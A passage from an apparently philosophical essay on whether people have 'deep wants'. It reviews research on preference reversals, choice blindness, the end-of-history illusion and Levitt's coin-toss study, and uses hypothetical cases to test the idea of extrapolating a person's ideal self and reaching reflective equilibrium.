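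They repeated the experiment with 14 students who played for real money on a roulette wheel and had several chances to reconsider. Six reversed themselves at every opportunity and five did so sometimes. In an interview transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic made available, one student had chosen the safe bet three times out of three, but his last prices were 550 points for the long shot and 400 for the safe bet. Someone could exploit him as follows:

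1. He buys the long shot for 550 points, which is what he says it is worth.
2. He trades it for the safe bet, which he would rather play.
3. He sells the safe bet for 400 points.

He has lost 150 points, owns neither bet, and can start again. The experimenters interviewed eleven students and urged them to remove the inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only after hearing how they could lose points in this way. Two refused, insisting that their answers showed how they really felt.

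The experimenters had made these bets nearly equal in average payoff, and a near tie is where we would least expect a firm preference. A defender of hidden wants could also argue that people do prefer the safe bet and are just bad at setting prices. Slovic reports that when he, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman traced the causes of the reversals, only 10 percent came from circular preferences, and nearly two-thirds came from overpricing the long shot. But he replies that there is no evidence that choices are the true measure of preference and prices the distorted one.

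Economists eventually got rid of preference reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The results don't show whether the traders discovered what they had preferred all along or whether the penalties trained them to be consistent.

The same thing happens when the stakes are higher. Slovic describes a study in which people compared two road-safety programs, one of which saved more lives but cost more for each life saved. When asked to choose, 67 percent picked the program that saved more lives. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programs equally attractive, and their figures implied that only 4 percent would pick that program. These results make it hard to say how much these people care, deep down, about saving lives cheaply.

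Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011), in *Preference Change through Choice*, cite a survey that bears more directly on deep wants. It asked people what was most important in their lives. When they chose from a list, 61.5 percent picked preparing their children for life, but only 4.6 percent gave a similar answer when they had to supply their own. A friend who asks only once, in only one way, therefore can't put much trust in the answer. The result doesn't show that parents lacked a settled concern for their children, since the list may have reminded them of something they thought too obvious to mention. Taylor's point about the overeater applies here too, because the words on offer may help to shape the concern.

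### Defending a choice one didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues used a card trick to test whether people know what they have chosen and why. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected face and asked the participant why they had chosen it.

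Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps, or 13 percent, at the time. Including swaps they later said they had suspected, they caught no more than 26 percent. When they missed a swap, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by mentioning a feature that only the wrong face had. One participant admired a woman's earrings, though the woman they had chosen wore none. Raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. The researchers call the effect *choice blindness*.

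Some participants instead gave reasons that fit the face they had originally chosen. Looking at a solemn face, they said they had chosen the woman because she was smiling. They hadn't noticed the swap, but they still had some access to their original reason.

The trick also works outside the laboratory. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues swapped jams and teas after supermarket shoppers had picked a favorite. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

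One could reply that few people have deep wants about jam. *Refining our understanding of choice* (2015) gives a philosophical version of this reply. Liking and preferring are closely related, it points out, so someone who has to explain a slight preference for the strawberry tart may borrow her reasons for liking the cheesecake. Moral choices are different, because nobody thinks lying is fine just because she feels like a change.

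Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with twelve statements, then used a hidden slip of paper to reverse two of the statements. Someone who had said the government should not monitor e-mail to fight crime might find that she had apparently said it should. Of the participants, 69 percent accepted at least one reversal, and 53 percent argued unmistakably for the opposite of what they had just said. Participants caught reversals of general principles no more often than reversals of topical issues. People with stronger opinions caught more reversals, but nearly a third of the reversals of the most extreme ratings still went unnoticed.

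These results count against treating people as the final authority on their deep wants, since people can sincerely stand behind a position because they mistakenly think they already hold it. But someone who fails to notice a swap may still have a preference, just as a diner may prefer the wine she ordered without noticing that the waiter has brought a different one.

In a later experiment, participants chose between the same pairs of faces twice. Johansson, Hall and Chater report that participants chose the same face again 93 percent of the time when there had been no swap, but only 56 percent of the time after a swap. The 93 percent figure is hard to explain if people make up their tastes from nothing each time, although some participants may simply have remembered their first choice. The drop to 56 percent shows that a false belief about one's own past can be enough to redirect a taste.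 So the participants had preferences before anyone asked them to explain, but many of those preferences weren't firm.

### Calling the good part the true self

Even if a person has firm wants, someone still has to decide which of them are deep, and that decision can depend on the values of whoever makes it. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) asked people to read short descriptions of others and judge what came from each person's "true self". Participants were more likely to attribute behavior to the true self if they considered it good than if they considered it bad.

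One of their characters, Mark, is a Christian who believes homosexuality is wrong and coaches others in resisting it, but he is attracted to men himself. Liberal readers were more inclined to find his true self in the attraction, and conservative readers in the belief. In a reversed story, Mark believes same-sex relationships are fine but has a gut feeling against them. Across both stories, readers tended to find his true self in whichever they approved of, the belief or the feeling. In related experiments by Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols, people thought a man's identity would change more if he lost his moral character than if he lost his memories.

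All the readers had the same facts about Mark. If a liberal and a conservative friend can agree about everything he feels, believes and would do, and still disagree about what he wants deep down, then at least one of them is partly expressing approval. A vivid sense of having seen the real person is therefore poor evidence of what that person wants deep down, though there may still be a fact about Mark for the friends to disagree about.

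The liberal friend can check her reasoning by imagining the two sides reversed. If she says that Mark's attraction is deep because feelings run deeper than doctrine, she should say the same about the other Mark's gut hostility. If she instead calls that hostility a leftover from his upbringing, her principle about feelings wasn't what led her to her verdict.

### When a denial counts as proof

A friend may also claim that someone has a deep want he denies. Sigmund Freud once told a patient that every dream fulfills a wish. She then dreamed that she was going to spend the summer with her mother-in-law, which she had taken trouble to avoid. Freud answered that she wished him to be wrong, and that her dream had fulfilled this wish.

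Karl Popper concluded from replies like this that psychoanalysis couldn't be tested at all. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum disagreed in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984), arguing that many of Freud's claims were testable. For example, if repressed homosexuality causes paranoia, paranoia should become rarer as the taboo on homosexuality weakens. Grünbaum objected instead to the evidence Freud got from his patients.

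Freud argued that patients recover only if the analyst's interpretations match something real in them, so a cure is evidence for the interpretation. Grünbaum replied that people also recover without analysis, or after quite different treatments. Without cures as evidence, a patient's agreement may show only that the analyst has persuaded her. Her memories and dreams can't settle whether the interpretation is right either, because she may know what he hopes to hear.

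Owen Wingrave's family could make both mistakes. If Owen admits that deep down he wants to be a soldier, they take this as proof, although they have been telling him so for years. If he denies it, they say that he is afraid to face it. But the two answers can't both support their claim. If *W* is the claim that Owen has the want, the rules of probability require that

*P(W) = P(W | admits) × P(admits) + P(W | denies) × P(denies)*

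Suppose the family think *W* is 60 percent likely to be true, and that he is equally likely to admit or deny it. If an admission would raise their confidence to 80 percent, a denial has to lower it to 40, because the two must average 60. If they decide that a denial should leave their confidence at 60, an admission must leave it there too.

People sometimes deny wants they have, so the family could be right. But to say anything about Owen, they must say in advance what would count against their claim. If he wants to be a soldier but is afraid, he should envy his cousins in uniform and warm to the idea once he feels safe. If he does neither, they should give up the claim. Their evidence should also favor their explanation over the simpler one that he hates military life, and it shouldn't consist of things they have coaxed him into saying.

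### What stays the same

Researchers have also followed people's values over time. Milton Rokeach asked people to rank eighteen aims, such as freedom, family security and a comfortable life, and to rank them again later. The typical correlation between a person's two rankings was between 0.7 and 0.8 after a few weeks, and still between 0.6 and 0.7 after more than a year, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. Michele Vecchione and colleagues followed 270 young Italians from age 20 to 28 and also found considerable stability, although some people changed a good deal.

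This is more stability than we would expect if people's answers depended mainly on the situation. Chater could reply that people repeat themselves because they remember their habits and earlier answers, but a want that lasts for years because of memory and habit is still a lasting want. A better reply is that these values are too general to answer many specific questions about what someone wants. A woman may rank family security above freedom at both 20 and 28 and still not know whether she wants to live near her parents.

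The laboratory tricks also fail with some wants. Johansson, Hall and Chater concede that no manipulation would make people choose death over cake. Somerville and McGowan (2016), in *Can chocolate cure blindness?*, found that children aged 8 to 12 often missed swapped faces, but only 10 to 20 percent missed a swap when choosing chocolates.

The evidence from politics is more mixed. During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered voters' answers to a policy survey so that the voters seemed to favor the other side. The voters detected no more than 22 percent of the changes. In an early account of the experiment, Johansson, Hall and Chater say that 10 percent of participants then switched sides and another 22 percent became undecided.

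In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) tried this in Argentina before a bitterly contested presidential election. Face to face, participants missed 60 percent of the changes to their answers, but none of those who had named a candidate switched. In an online version that more than 3,000 people finished, 5 percent of those who saw altered answers changed their vote, compared with 3.9 percent of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. People who missed both changes online were on average less sure of the altered answers than of their own, so they seem to have registered at some level that the altered answers were wrong.

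In Rieznik and colleagues' face-to-face test, the estimated detection rate reached only about 40 percent when people fully agreed with a statement, although the researchers say that it is almost impossible to fool someone who agrees very strongly. But the Argentine voters stayed loyal to their candidate even when they accepted answers that favored his rival.

These effects are not limited to trivial matters. They seem to depend more on whether someone has already settled a question and lived with the answer. Slovic expects people to construct their preferences when a choice is important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, and his examples include careers and surgical treatments. The choice of what kind of person to be is important and unfamiliar. Ines has never lived alone on the coast, so her wish to live there is probably less settled than a child's love of chocolate.

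### A vague notion that still gives some answers

Chater may be right that nobody carries around a finished list of wants, but a want can be real without being on a list. The most widely held theory says that a desire is a disposition to act, much as a glass's fragility is a disposition to break if dropped. If that is right, a person can have a desire even if she works out on the spot what to say about it. Bekinschtein (2018), reviewing *The Mind Is Flat*, loves the idea that we improvise our thoughts but is reluctant to accept that we have no desires. He can accept the first claim without the second, because improvisation can still follow a stable pattern, as when a jazz pianist improvises every solo in a style that listeners recognize.

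A pattern like this can be clear in some places and missing in others. The rule for comparing Ines's two lives, which ranked one above the other only if all her informed selves agreed, can be extended to any claim about deep wants. "She wants X deep down" is

- true if she would want X under every reasonable way of extrapolating her,
- false if she would want X under none of them,
- and otherwise neither true nor false.

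Like the notion of baldness, this one can have undecided cases without being defective. The rule can also handle Slovic's experiments if we require the extrapolated person to give the same answer however we word the question. The students then have no deep preference between the two bets, though they still prefer cake to death.

Suppose Marta is forty, works long hours as a lawyer and often snaps at her children when she gets home. She sometimes thinks about becoming a teacher. Her mother insists that deep down Marta wants to be devout. We can extrapolate her in four ways:

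- **Informed Marta** knows how her temper affects the children, what a teacher's day is like and what goes on in her mother's congregation.
- **Rested Marta** learns nothing new but has three quiet months to think.
- **Wished-for Marta** has lost her fear of looking unsuccessful, which the actual Marta wishes she didn't have.
- **Gradual Marta** changes by Christiano's small steps, approving each one in advance.

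Suppose they would answer like this:

| | To be patient with her children | To be a teacher instead of a lawyer | To be devout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed Marta | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rested Marta | Yes | No | No |
| Wished-for Marta | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gradual Marta | Yes | No | No |
| **Does she want it deep down?** | **True** | **No answer** | **False** |

Marta wants deep down to be patient, even though she shouted at her son this evening. Her mother is wrong about religion. A friend who says Marta has always really wanted to teach is claiming too much, and so is a colleague who says she is a lawyer at heart. But all four versions of Marta might want work helping particular people. If so, Marta does have that more general want, and she could act on it by taking different clients or tutoring on Saturdays.

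The account doesn't settle whether Marta should leave her job. A vote among different versions of her wouldn't settle it either, because the result would depend on which versions were included, as it did in the parliament.

It also leaves open which extrapolations are reasonable. Marta's mother may propose a fifth Marta, who has spent ten years in the congregation and is now devout. If we accept her, the claim about religion changes from false to neither true nor false. If we instead drop Rested Marta and Gradual Marta, it becomes true that Marta wants to teach. Adding versions of Marta can only reduce the number of claims that are settled, and dropping them can only do the reverse, so anyone with a stake in the verdict has a reason to edit the list.

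Some procedures are easy to rule out, such as consulting Yudkowsky's potted plant, or any procedure that someone picked because of where it leads, which is presumably why Marta's mother picked hers. But a curious friend with no stake in the answer might also suggest ten years in the congregation, arguing that nobody can understand a religious life from outside. Carlsmith would say that deciding whether to include those ten years is partly a decision about values, and Marta may be as unsure about that decision as she is about teaching.

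Her friends and her mother could at least agree on a list before finding out what each Marta would say. Otherwise they will probably do what the readers did with Mark, and decide that whatever leads to the Marta they admire is the most reasonable. Even if they agree on a list, they may disagree about whether ten years in the congregation would show what Marta wants or just change it.

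## Do people who become what they wanted to be accept the result?

Nobody can check what the four imagined Martas would say. But some people really do become who they wanted to be, and we can ask them whether they are glad. If they often aren't, that seems to count against looking for a person's deep wants in her ideal of herself, as Yudkowsky does when he extrapolates toward the person she wished she were. The argument runs like this:

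1. People form ideals of the kind of person they want to be.
2. Some of them become that kind of person.
3. Many of those who do then reject what they have become.
4. If someone rejects an ideal after reaching it, it wasn't what she wanted deep down.
5. So many people's ideals aren't what they want deep down.
6. So asking what someone would want if she matched her ideal is an unreliable way to find out what she wants deep down.

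Premises 1, 2 and 3 are empirical. Few people would dispute the first, and the second is easy to accept as long as "some" can mean a few. The third needs evidence. Premise 4 is a philosophical claim that no survey could establish. Step 5 relies on the unstated assumption that people who reach their ideals are like people who never do, and step 6 relies on the unstated assumption that an extrapolated person would react like someone who has lived through the change.

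### Four reasons to reject an ideal

Suppose Ines spends ten years making herself sociable, succeeds, and at thirty-five wishes she hadn't. She might have any of four complaints:

- **Wrong forecast.** She thought a house full of friends would cure her loneliness, and it hasn't.
- **High cost.** She likes being sociable, but she gave up her painting and neglected her sister to get there, and she wouldn't do that again.
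- **Changed values.** Her life is just as she pictured it, and it cost what she expected. But she used to think that being popular mattered a great deal, and somewhere along the way she stopped thinking so.
- **Objection either way.** She complains about the noise, but if she had stayed shy she would have complained just as bitterly about the quiet. Yudkowsky calls this muddle.

To distinguish these, we can imagine telling Ines at twenty-five how the sociable life would go and what she would lose by it, without telling her what she would think of it afterwards or changing anything she cares about.

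| Her complaint at thirty-five | What she would have said at twenty-five, knowing the facts | Are her values reflectively unstable? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong forecast | "Then I don't want it. I wanted to stop being lonely." | No |
| High cost | "I'd love to be like that, but not at that price." | No |
| Changed values | "Yes, that's exactly what I want." | Yes |
| Objection either way | She would have objected to becoming sociable and to staying shy | Yes |

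If her forecast was wrong, Ines still wants to stop being lonely, as she did at twenty-five, and sociability, her box A, was only a means to that. If she had to give up too much, she still values company, painting and her sister, and has only learned how much of one she had to lose to gain another. In both cases she keeps the values she started with. If her values changed, she rejects the ones that led her to seek the change. If she would have objected either way, she can't endorse whatever result she reaches. So only the last two cases are reflective instability.

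The boundaries aren't always sharp. If Ines had only a vague idea of what she hoped to get from company, it may be impossible to tell whether she learned that company doesn't provide what she wanted or stopped wanting it.

The argument against extrapolation depends on cases where people reject their ideals because their preferences are unstable. If people mostly reject them because of wrong forecasts or serious drawbacks, we shouldn't take ideals at face value, but we have more reason to extrapolate. Extrapolation that gives people more information is supposed to correct those forecasts and reveal those drawbacks.

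Premise 4 is also least convincing in the unstable cases. If Ines's values changed, she may have wanted to be sociable as deeply as anyone wants anything, and later stopped wanting it. Whether her earlier or later self is right is a separate question. If she would have objected both to becoming sociable and to staying shy, there may be no fact about which she wanted, so it would be misleading to say that deep down she wanted to stay shy.

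### How well people foresee their own changes

Changed values could be a common reason for rejection if people's values change more than they expect. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, nearly all of them recruited through a television show's website. In the main studies, they asked some people what they had been like ten years earlier and others what they expected to be like in ten years. They then compared, for example, thirty-year-olds' predictions with forty-year-olds' memories.

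People predicted less change in themselves than people ten years older remembered. This was true of the personality ratings of 7,519 people, of how much 2,717 people cared about values such as security and success, and of the favorite foods, hobbies and best friends of 7,130 people. The regression coefficients were −0.14 for personality, −0.46 for values and −0.19 for preferences, where a negative number means that predicted change was smaller than remembered change. The gap in values narrowed with age but persisted among people over fifty.

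Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the researchers relied on people's memories instead of measuring how much they had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to address this by examining another survey, in which 3,808 adults took a personality test twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where 1 means no change, the two tests agreed at 0.52. In the researchers' own sample, remembered change gave 0.51 and predicted change gave 0.65. So people seem to remember about the right amount of change but predict too little. However, the two surveys used different questionnaires, and people's moods may differ between tests taken years apart in a way they don't when people rate their present and future selves in one sitting.

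Berreby describes a different objection from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. Someone can expect to change a good deal without knowing which changes to predict. Suppose Ines thinks each of five favorites (food, music, hobby, vacation and best friend) has a 40 percent chance of being different in ten years. Her best guess about each is that it will stay the same, so she predicts no changes. These predictions are not mistaken, even though she should expect two of the five to change.

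The same problem affects ratings on a scale. If *c* is a person's present rating and *X* is her uncertain future rating, then

*|E(X) − c| ≤ E|X − c|*

The left side is the change implied by Ines's best single forecast, and the right side is the amount of change she should expect. If she rates her sociability at 4 and thinks she is equally likely to end up at 2 or 6, her best forecast is 4, which implies no change, even though she is sure she will change by two points. Quoidbach and colleagues partly met this objection by asking another 1,163 people directly how much they had changed as a person and how much they thought they would. People again predicted less change than others remembered, but this result depends on memory too.

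Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, followed the same people over time. They asked 155 college students to rate their personality and values and to predict their ratings a year later. They did the same with 203 graduating students over four months, and added a general-knowledge quiz. On average across the measures, the students changed by 0.72 standard deviations more than they had predicted and 0.51 more than they later remembered. The memory errors that worried Jarrett may therefore make the illusion look smaller than it is.

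Part of this apparent change was probably noise. When other people took the researchers' five-item personality questionnaire twice within two weeks, their answers correlated at about 0.80. A ten-item version was more reliable, at 0.92, and was the only measure that didn't show the general pattern.

Random error is a less likely explanation for the students' optimism, because errors in both directions would cancel out in an average. The students expected to improve by 0.22 standard deviations more than they did. In the year-long study, about half of them ended up lower overall on traits that most people consider desirable, such as conscientiousness and emotional stability. On a 100-point scale, these students had predicted an average rise of 3.6 points but fell by 12.3. The other half had predicted a rise of 7.7 and rose by 13.1.

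Researchers have had a similar dispute about life satisfaction. In *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction* (2019), Harris and Busseri used a survey in which 2,390 American adults rated their lives from 0 to 10 and predicted their ratings ten years ahead. Nine years later, 36 percent had changed more than they predicted, 26 percent had changed less, and 38 percent had changed by the amount they predicted. In *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (2020), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, who discovered the illusion, analyzed 3,909 people from the same survey and found that actual changes were on average 0.15 points larger than predicted ones. They compared people to the elevators in a skyscraper, which keep moving even though their average height hardly changes.

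Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, replied that the direction of change matters as well as the amount. Of the adults under fifty, 56 percent ended up less satisfied than they had predicted, and only 15 percent ended up more satisfied. Direction matters more than amount for the argument about ideals, because a woman whose life turns out worse than she hoped has made a wrong forecast, whether or not she foresaw how much she would change.

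The Psychologist reports that Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura found differences between cultures in how prone people are to the illusion. Their first study drew on about 5,000 middle-aged Japanese and Americans.

Psychologists call the prediction of one's own feelings *affective forecasting*. In a 1998 study, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues found that university teachers overestimated how much a tenure decision would affect their happiness in the following years. Linda Levine and colleagues objected in 2012 that researchers often ask people to predict how they will feel about an event, but later ask them how they feel in general. Someone denied tenure may be happy most of the time but miserable whenever she thinks about it. Gilbert and Timothy Wilson replied that people overestimate their reactions even when the two questions match.

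People make many wrong forecasts about their later selves, and they probably underestimate how much their values will change. But people can change their values without rejecting their earlier ones. A woman who cared about adventure at twenty and security at forty may think that each was right for her at the time.

### People who reached their goals

Niemiec, Ryan and Deci (2009), in *The path taken*, studied people who had got what they were aiming for. They surveyed recent college graduates (147, according to Baer (2014)) one year and two years after graduation. The graduates rated how important seven goals were to them, how far they had attained each one, and how well or badly they felt. The researchers classed three of the goals as extrinsic (money, fame and an appealing image) and four as intrinsic (personal growth, close relationships, community involvement and physical health).

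Graduates who cared more about a goal of either kind tended to attain more of it. Those who attained more of the intrinsic goals had better psychological health, but those who attained more of the extrinsic goals did not, and they showed more signs of ill-being. Niemiec and colleagues think intrinsic goals help because they satisfy needs for autonomy, competence and closeness to others. Changes over the year in how well these needs were met accounted for the link between increased attainment of intrinsic goals and better health.

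The graduates who got rich or famous and felt worse don't clearly support premise 3, because people can feel bad without rejecting their goals. An anxious, well-paid graduate may still want to be well paid, and may think the anxiety is worth it. If she does change her mind, she may just have forecast wrongly, since people often expect money to make them happy. The study also can't show that attaining the goals caused the difference, because anxious people may already be more drawn to money.

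The results for intrinsic goals count against premise 3. Wanting to grow as a person, or to be close to others, is much more like having an ideal of oneself than wanting a high salary is. The graduates who got further toward these goals were doing better, which would be surprising if they had come to reject what they achieved. This evidence is not conclusive, because one year is a short time and the graduates were rating goals from the researchers' list. Ines might rate close relationships as very important and still have an ideal of herself that is not on the list.

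### People who let a coin decide

Comparing people who change their lives with people who don't is misleading, because the two groups already differ in many other ways. In *Heads or Tails* (2020), the economist Steven Levitt reports an experiment that avoided this problem, using a website where people who couldn't make a decision could let a coin toss decide for them. The site collected 22,511 usable tosses in about a year, on questions ranging from whether to quit a job or leave a partner to whether to grow a beard. Levitt surveyed the participants again after two months and after six.

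Chance alone determined who got heads, which generally meant making the change, so the two groups should have been alike at the start. After two months, people who got heads were about 25 percentage points more likely to have made the change. For important decisions, the difference was 11 points. Levitt could then estimate how much making the change affected happiness:

*effect of changing = (average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) ÷ (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)*

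The division is necessary because most people would have done the same thing whichever way the coin fell. If heads led only 11 more people in every 100 to change, those 11 have to account for any difference in happiness between the groups. A difference of 0.1 standard deviations would then mean an effect of about 0.9 for the people the coin swayed. Dividing by such a small number also magnifies any difference due to luck.

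In *Heads or Tails*, an earlier version of the paper, Levitt (2016) estimated that making an important change raised happiness six months later by about one standard deviation. Quitting a job and breaking up had especially large effects. Changes on less important questions had no measurable effect.

Levitt also asked people at two months whether they had made the right decision and whether they would make it again. Answers to these questions are closer to endorsement than reports of happiness are. People whose coin toss came up for change were substantially more likely to answer yes to both.

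Levitt's results suggest that people don't usually reject the results of big changes in their lives. But his participants were mostly young, male and well educated, and many knew him from his popular books and podcast. They were also unable to decide, so we can learn little from them about someone who has clearly wanted one thing for years. And because a person can quit a job without becoming any different, the experiment is better evidence about how people judge decisions than about how they judge ideals of themselves.

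### People who set out to change themselves

Some of Levitt's participants did want to change themselves, and used the coin toss to decide whether to quit smoking or drinking, start volunteering, or break a bad habit. Most people whose question was about a bad habit reported following the coin. But friends or relatives reported that only 21 percent of those who said they had tried to break one had succeeded after two months, and 24 percent after six. Levitt's estimates suggest that trying made people slightly less happy, though this could be due to chance. He suspects the reason is that habits are hard to break. If he is right, these people were frustrated at failing to change, which isn't evidence that they would reject the person they wanted to become.

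People can deliberately change their personalities, at least a little. In a randomized trial published in 2021, Mirjam Stieger and colleagues gave about 1,500 people a three-month smartphone coaching program. The participants chose which trait to change, such as becoming more outgoing or better organized. By their own reports, they moved about half a standard deviation in the direction they wanted. Friends and relatives also noticed the change in people who wanted more of a trait, and the change was still present three months later.

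This supports a weak form of premise 2. But a person who has become half a standard deviation more outgoing is still much the same person, and six months is too short for most people to find out whether they would reject the change. Ines's ten years of making friends would change much more about her than three months of coaching, and might give her far more to regret.

The trial and Levitt's follow-up surveys also suggest that most people who fall short of their ideals never learn what it would be like to reach them. Someone who has failed to quit smoking five times can tell us very little about being a nonsmoker, so we can't count her as accepting or rejecting her ideal.

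### Why gladness and regret are both hard to read

People get used to what they have become and find reasons for it. Someone who has spent ten years and lost several friends becoming a surgeon would find it painful to conclude that she should have stayed a teacher. Levitt worried about this kind of self-deception, so he asked friends and relatives how happy the participants were. They reported about the same gains from important changes as the participants did. This makes it less likely that the participants were only pretending to be happy, though the friends and relatives may have based their ratings on what the participants had told them.

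The friends' ratings can't detect self-justification that succeeds, because a surgeon who persuades herself that becoming one was right for her may really be happier, and her friends will be correct to say so. The choice-blindness experiments showed that people with only a moment to think can defend choices they never made. Someone who has had ten years to justify what she has become will presumably do it more thoroughly. The surgeon's gladness may therefore come partly from being a surgeon and partly from being unable to undo the choice.

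The people who reach an ideal are also not a random sample of those who wanted to. Suppose 100 people set out to become more ambitious, and 40 succeed. Of these, 36 are glad, so 90 percent seem to accept the result. But suppose 25 of the other 60 gave up because they disliked what they were turning into. Including them, 29 of the 65 people who learned something about being ambitious rejected it, or 45 percent. Neither figure includes the 35 who gave up for other reasons, some of whom might have been delighted if they had continued.

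Surveys can add a similar distortion. In Levitt's study, among people whose friends rated them happier than average, about 90 percent of those who had made an important change answered the two-month survey, compared with 84 percent of those who hadn't. Among the less happy, the gap was only about one percentage point. Happy people who had changed were especially likely to be counted. Levitt found no sign that this affected his comparison between heads and tails, but it would affect a survey that only asked people who had changed whether they were glad.

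Regret is also imperfect evidence, even if Carlsmith is right that it is more informative than approval. Any of Ines's four complaints can make her regret what she did, but two of them don't involve unstable values. She is also comparing her life with one she never lived. She remembers the dull evenings with her friends, but she may overlook the problems she would have had in the quiet house on the coast, such as a leaking roof. If she had gone there, she might have longed just as much for a life with parties.

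Asking people only once whether they accept what they have become can mislead us in either direction, because their answer may change. A new father who hasn't slept for a month may say he rejects what he has become, then say the opposite a year later. A recent convert may be overjoyed, then leave the faith after five years.

### Whether people often reject what they become

None of these studies shows that people *often* reject an ideal after reaching it. Quoidbach and colleagues open their 2013 paper by saying that people aren't always thrilled with the decisions their earlier selves made, such as adults who pay to remove the tattoos they got as teenagers. But we can't tell how common such people are without also counting the adults who still like their tattoos, and choosing a tattoo is very different from choosing an ideal of oneself.

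The better evidence suggests that people forecast wrongly, expecting to improve more than they do and their lives to become more satisfying than they turn out to be. Niemiec and colleagues found that attaining money and fame didn't improve graduates' mental health, but attaining personal growth and friendship was associated with feeling better. In Levitt's coin-toss study, people whose toss led them to make a change were more likely to stand by their decision than those whose toss came up for staying put.

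So premise 3 should say that *some* people reject what they become. With that change, steps 5 and 6 no longer follow. It follows instead that a person's ideal can be mistaken, and that anyone who extrapolates toward it should check whether her reasons for wanting it would still hold if she knew more. Fred's hope of hating nobody was checked this way when his preferences were extrapolated.

The studies also don't show that people rarely reject their ideals. They either followed people for a few months or years or asked about satisfaction rather than ideals, so they could easily have missed many rejections.

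### A study that would test the argument

Researchers could test premise 3 directly if they recorded people's ideals in advance and followed everyone, including those who gave up. They might recruit 2,000 adults who each describe, in their own words, a kind of person they want to become. The study could go like this:

1. **Record the starting point.** Each person writes down why she wants to be like that, what she expects it to be like, and what she would give up for it. She also says how she would feel about never getting there. The researchers keep these statements, so that nobody has to rely on her memory later.
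2. **Assign help at random.** Half of the participants get coaching and money toward the change now, and the other half get it two years later. This separates the effects of changing from the effects of being the sort of person who changes.
3. **Measure the change from outside.** Friends who don't know who has had the coaching rate how close each person has come to the ideal she described.
4. **Ask repeatedly for ten years.** At each interview, the researchers ask whether she would go back if she could do so easily, and offer real help to anyone who says yes. A woman who grumbles but turns down the help probably hasn't rejected what she has become.
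5. **Compare her complaints with her first statement.** If she says that company didn't cure her loneliness, and she wrote at the start that this was why she wanted it, her forecast was wrong. If she got everything she described at a price she had accepted, and no longer wants it, her values have probably changed.

The last step depends on how well people described their reasons, so the researchers should add a second test. They could write an accurate account of life for people who reached a given ideal, leaving out whether those people are glad, and show it to newcomers who have the same ideal but haven't yet acted on it. If the newcomers lose interest, the people who rejected the ideal had probably made a wrong forecast or underestimated the sacrifices. If the newcomers still want it, that suggests the values of those who rejected it had changed. Participants still waiting for coaching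 would help identify people who object either way, since some would complain about staying as they are and then about the change once they had made it.

Suppose 400 people reach their ideals and 100 of them reject the result. How strongly this supports premise 3 depends on why they reject it. If 60 had made wrong forecasts and 25 had given up too much to reach their ideals, only 15 would have changed their values or objected whatever the outcome. That is fewer than 4 percent of the 400, and extrapolating with better information could in principle have predicted the other 85 rejections. If instead 85 of the rejections came from unstable values, the argument would be much stronger. Informed newcomers would then want to become people who regretted the change, and more facts about that life would not bring the two groups to agree.

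## Does reflection settle, and does it settle in one place?

Values that have changed once can change again. Ines might spend ten years becoming sociable, wish she hadn't, move to the coast, and at fifty start missing the parties. If her values kept changing like this forever, it would be hard to say that those she held at any one stage were what she wanted deep down. We would have a better candidate if she reached values that stopped changing with further thought, and a better one still if she would have reached the same values by any route. Philosophers have mostly studied such reflection in the case of moral beliefs. They call the state in which it settles *reflective equilibrium*. Giovanni was trying to reach it with his three beliefs about suits and drowning children.

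### Making judgments and principles fit

In the 1950s Nelson Goodman asked what justifies our rules of inference. He answered that we accept a rule because it fits the particular inferences we are willing to make, and accept an inference because it fits our rules. When the two clash, we amend whichever we are more willing to give up. John Rawls applied this method to morality in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and named it reflective equilibrium.

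Suppose Marta, the overworked lawyer, starts with three judgments about promises she made to her children:

- It was wrong to miss her son's school play to polish a brief that could have waited.
- It was right to leave her daughter's birthday party when the police arrested a client.
- It is fine to answer work e-mail at dinner, although she promised not to.

She looks for a principle behind these judgments and tries "never let work break a promise to the children". This explains why she was wrong to miss the play, but it also implies she was wrong to leave the party. She is much surer that she was right to help the arrested client than she is of the principle, so she amends it: work may break a promise to the children only if someone would otherwise come to serious harm. The new principle fits her judgments about the play and the party, but not her judgment about the e-mail. She realizes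 she approved of the e-mail only because everyone at her firm does it, so she gives up that judgment and puts her phone in a drawer.

Marta first changed a principle to keep a judgment, then gave up a judgment to keep the principle. According to *Reflective Equilibrium*, an article on Encyclopedia.com, each such choice depends on what the person herself, after due consideration, thinks is most likely to be correct.

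According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, Rawls limited the process to *considered* judgments, which a person makes when she is reasonably well informed, isn't upset or frightened, and has nothing to gain from the answer. Marta's view of e-mail might fail this test, since it suits her. He also let people discard judgments they have little confidence in. Carl Knight and others object to that. A man with far-right commitments may also feel an uncertain pull toward equality, and if he discards it at the start, he never finds out whether an argument would have strengthened it. The same goes for a hesitant wish to be a different kind of person.

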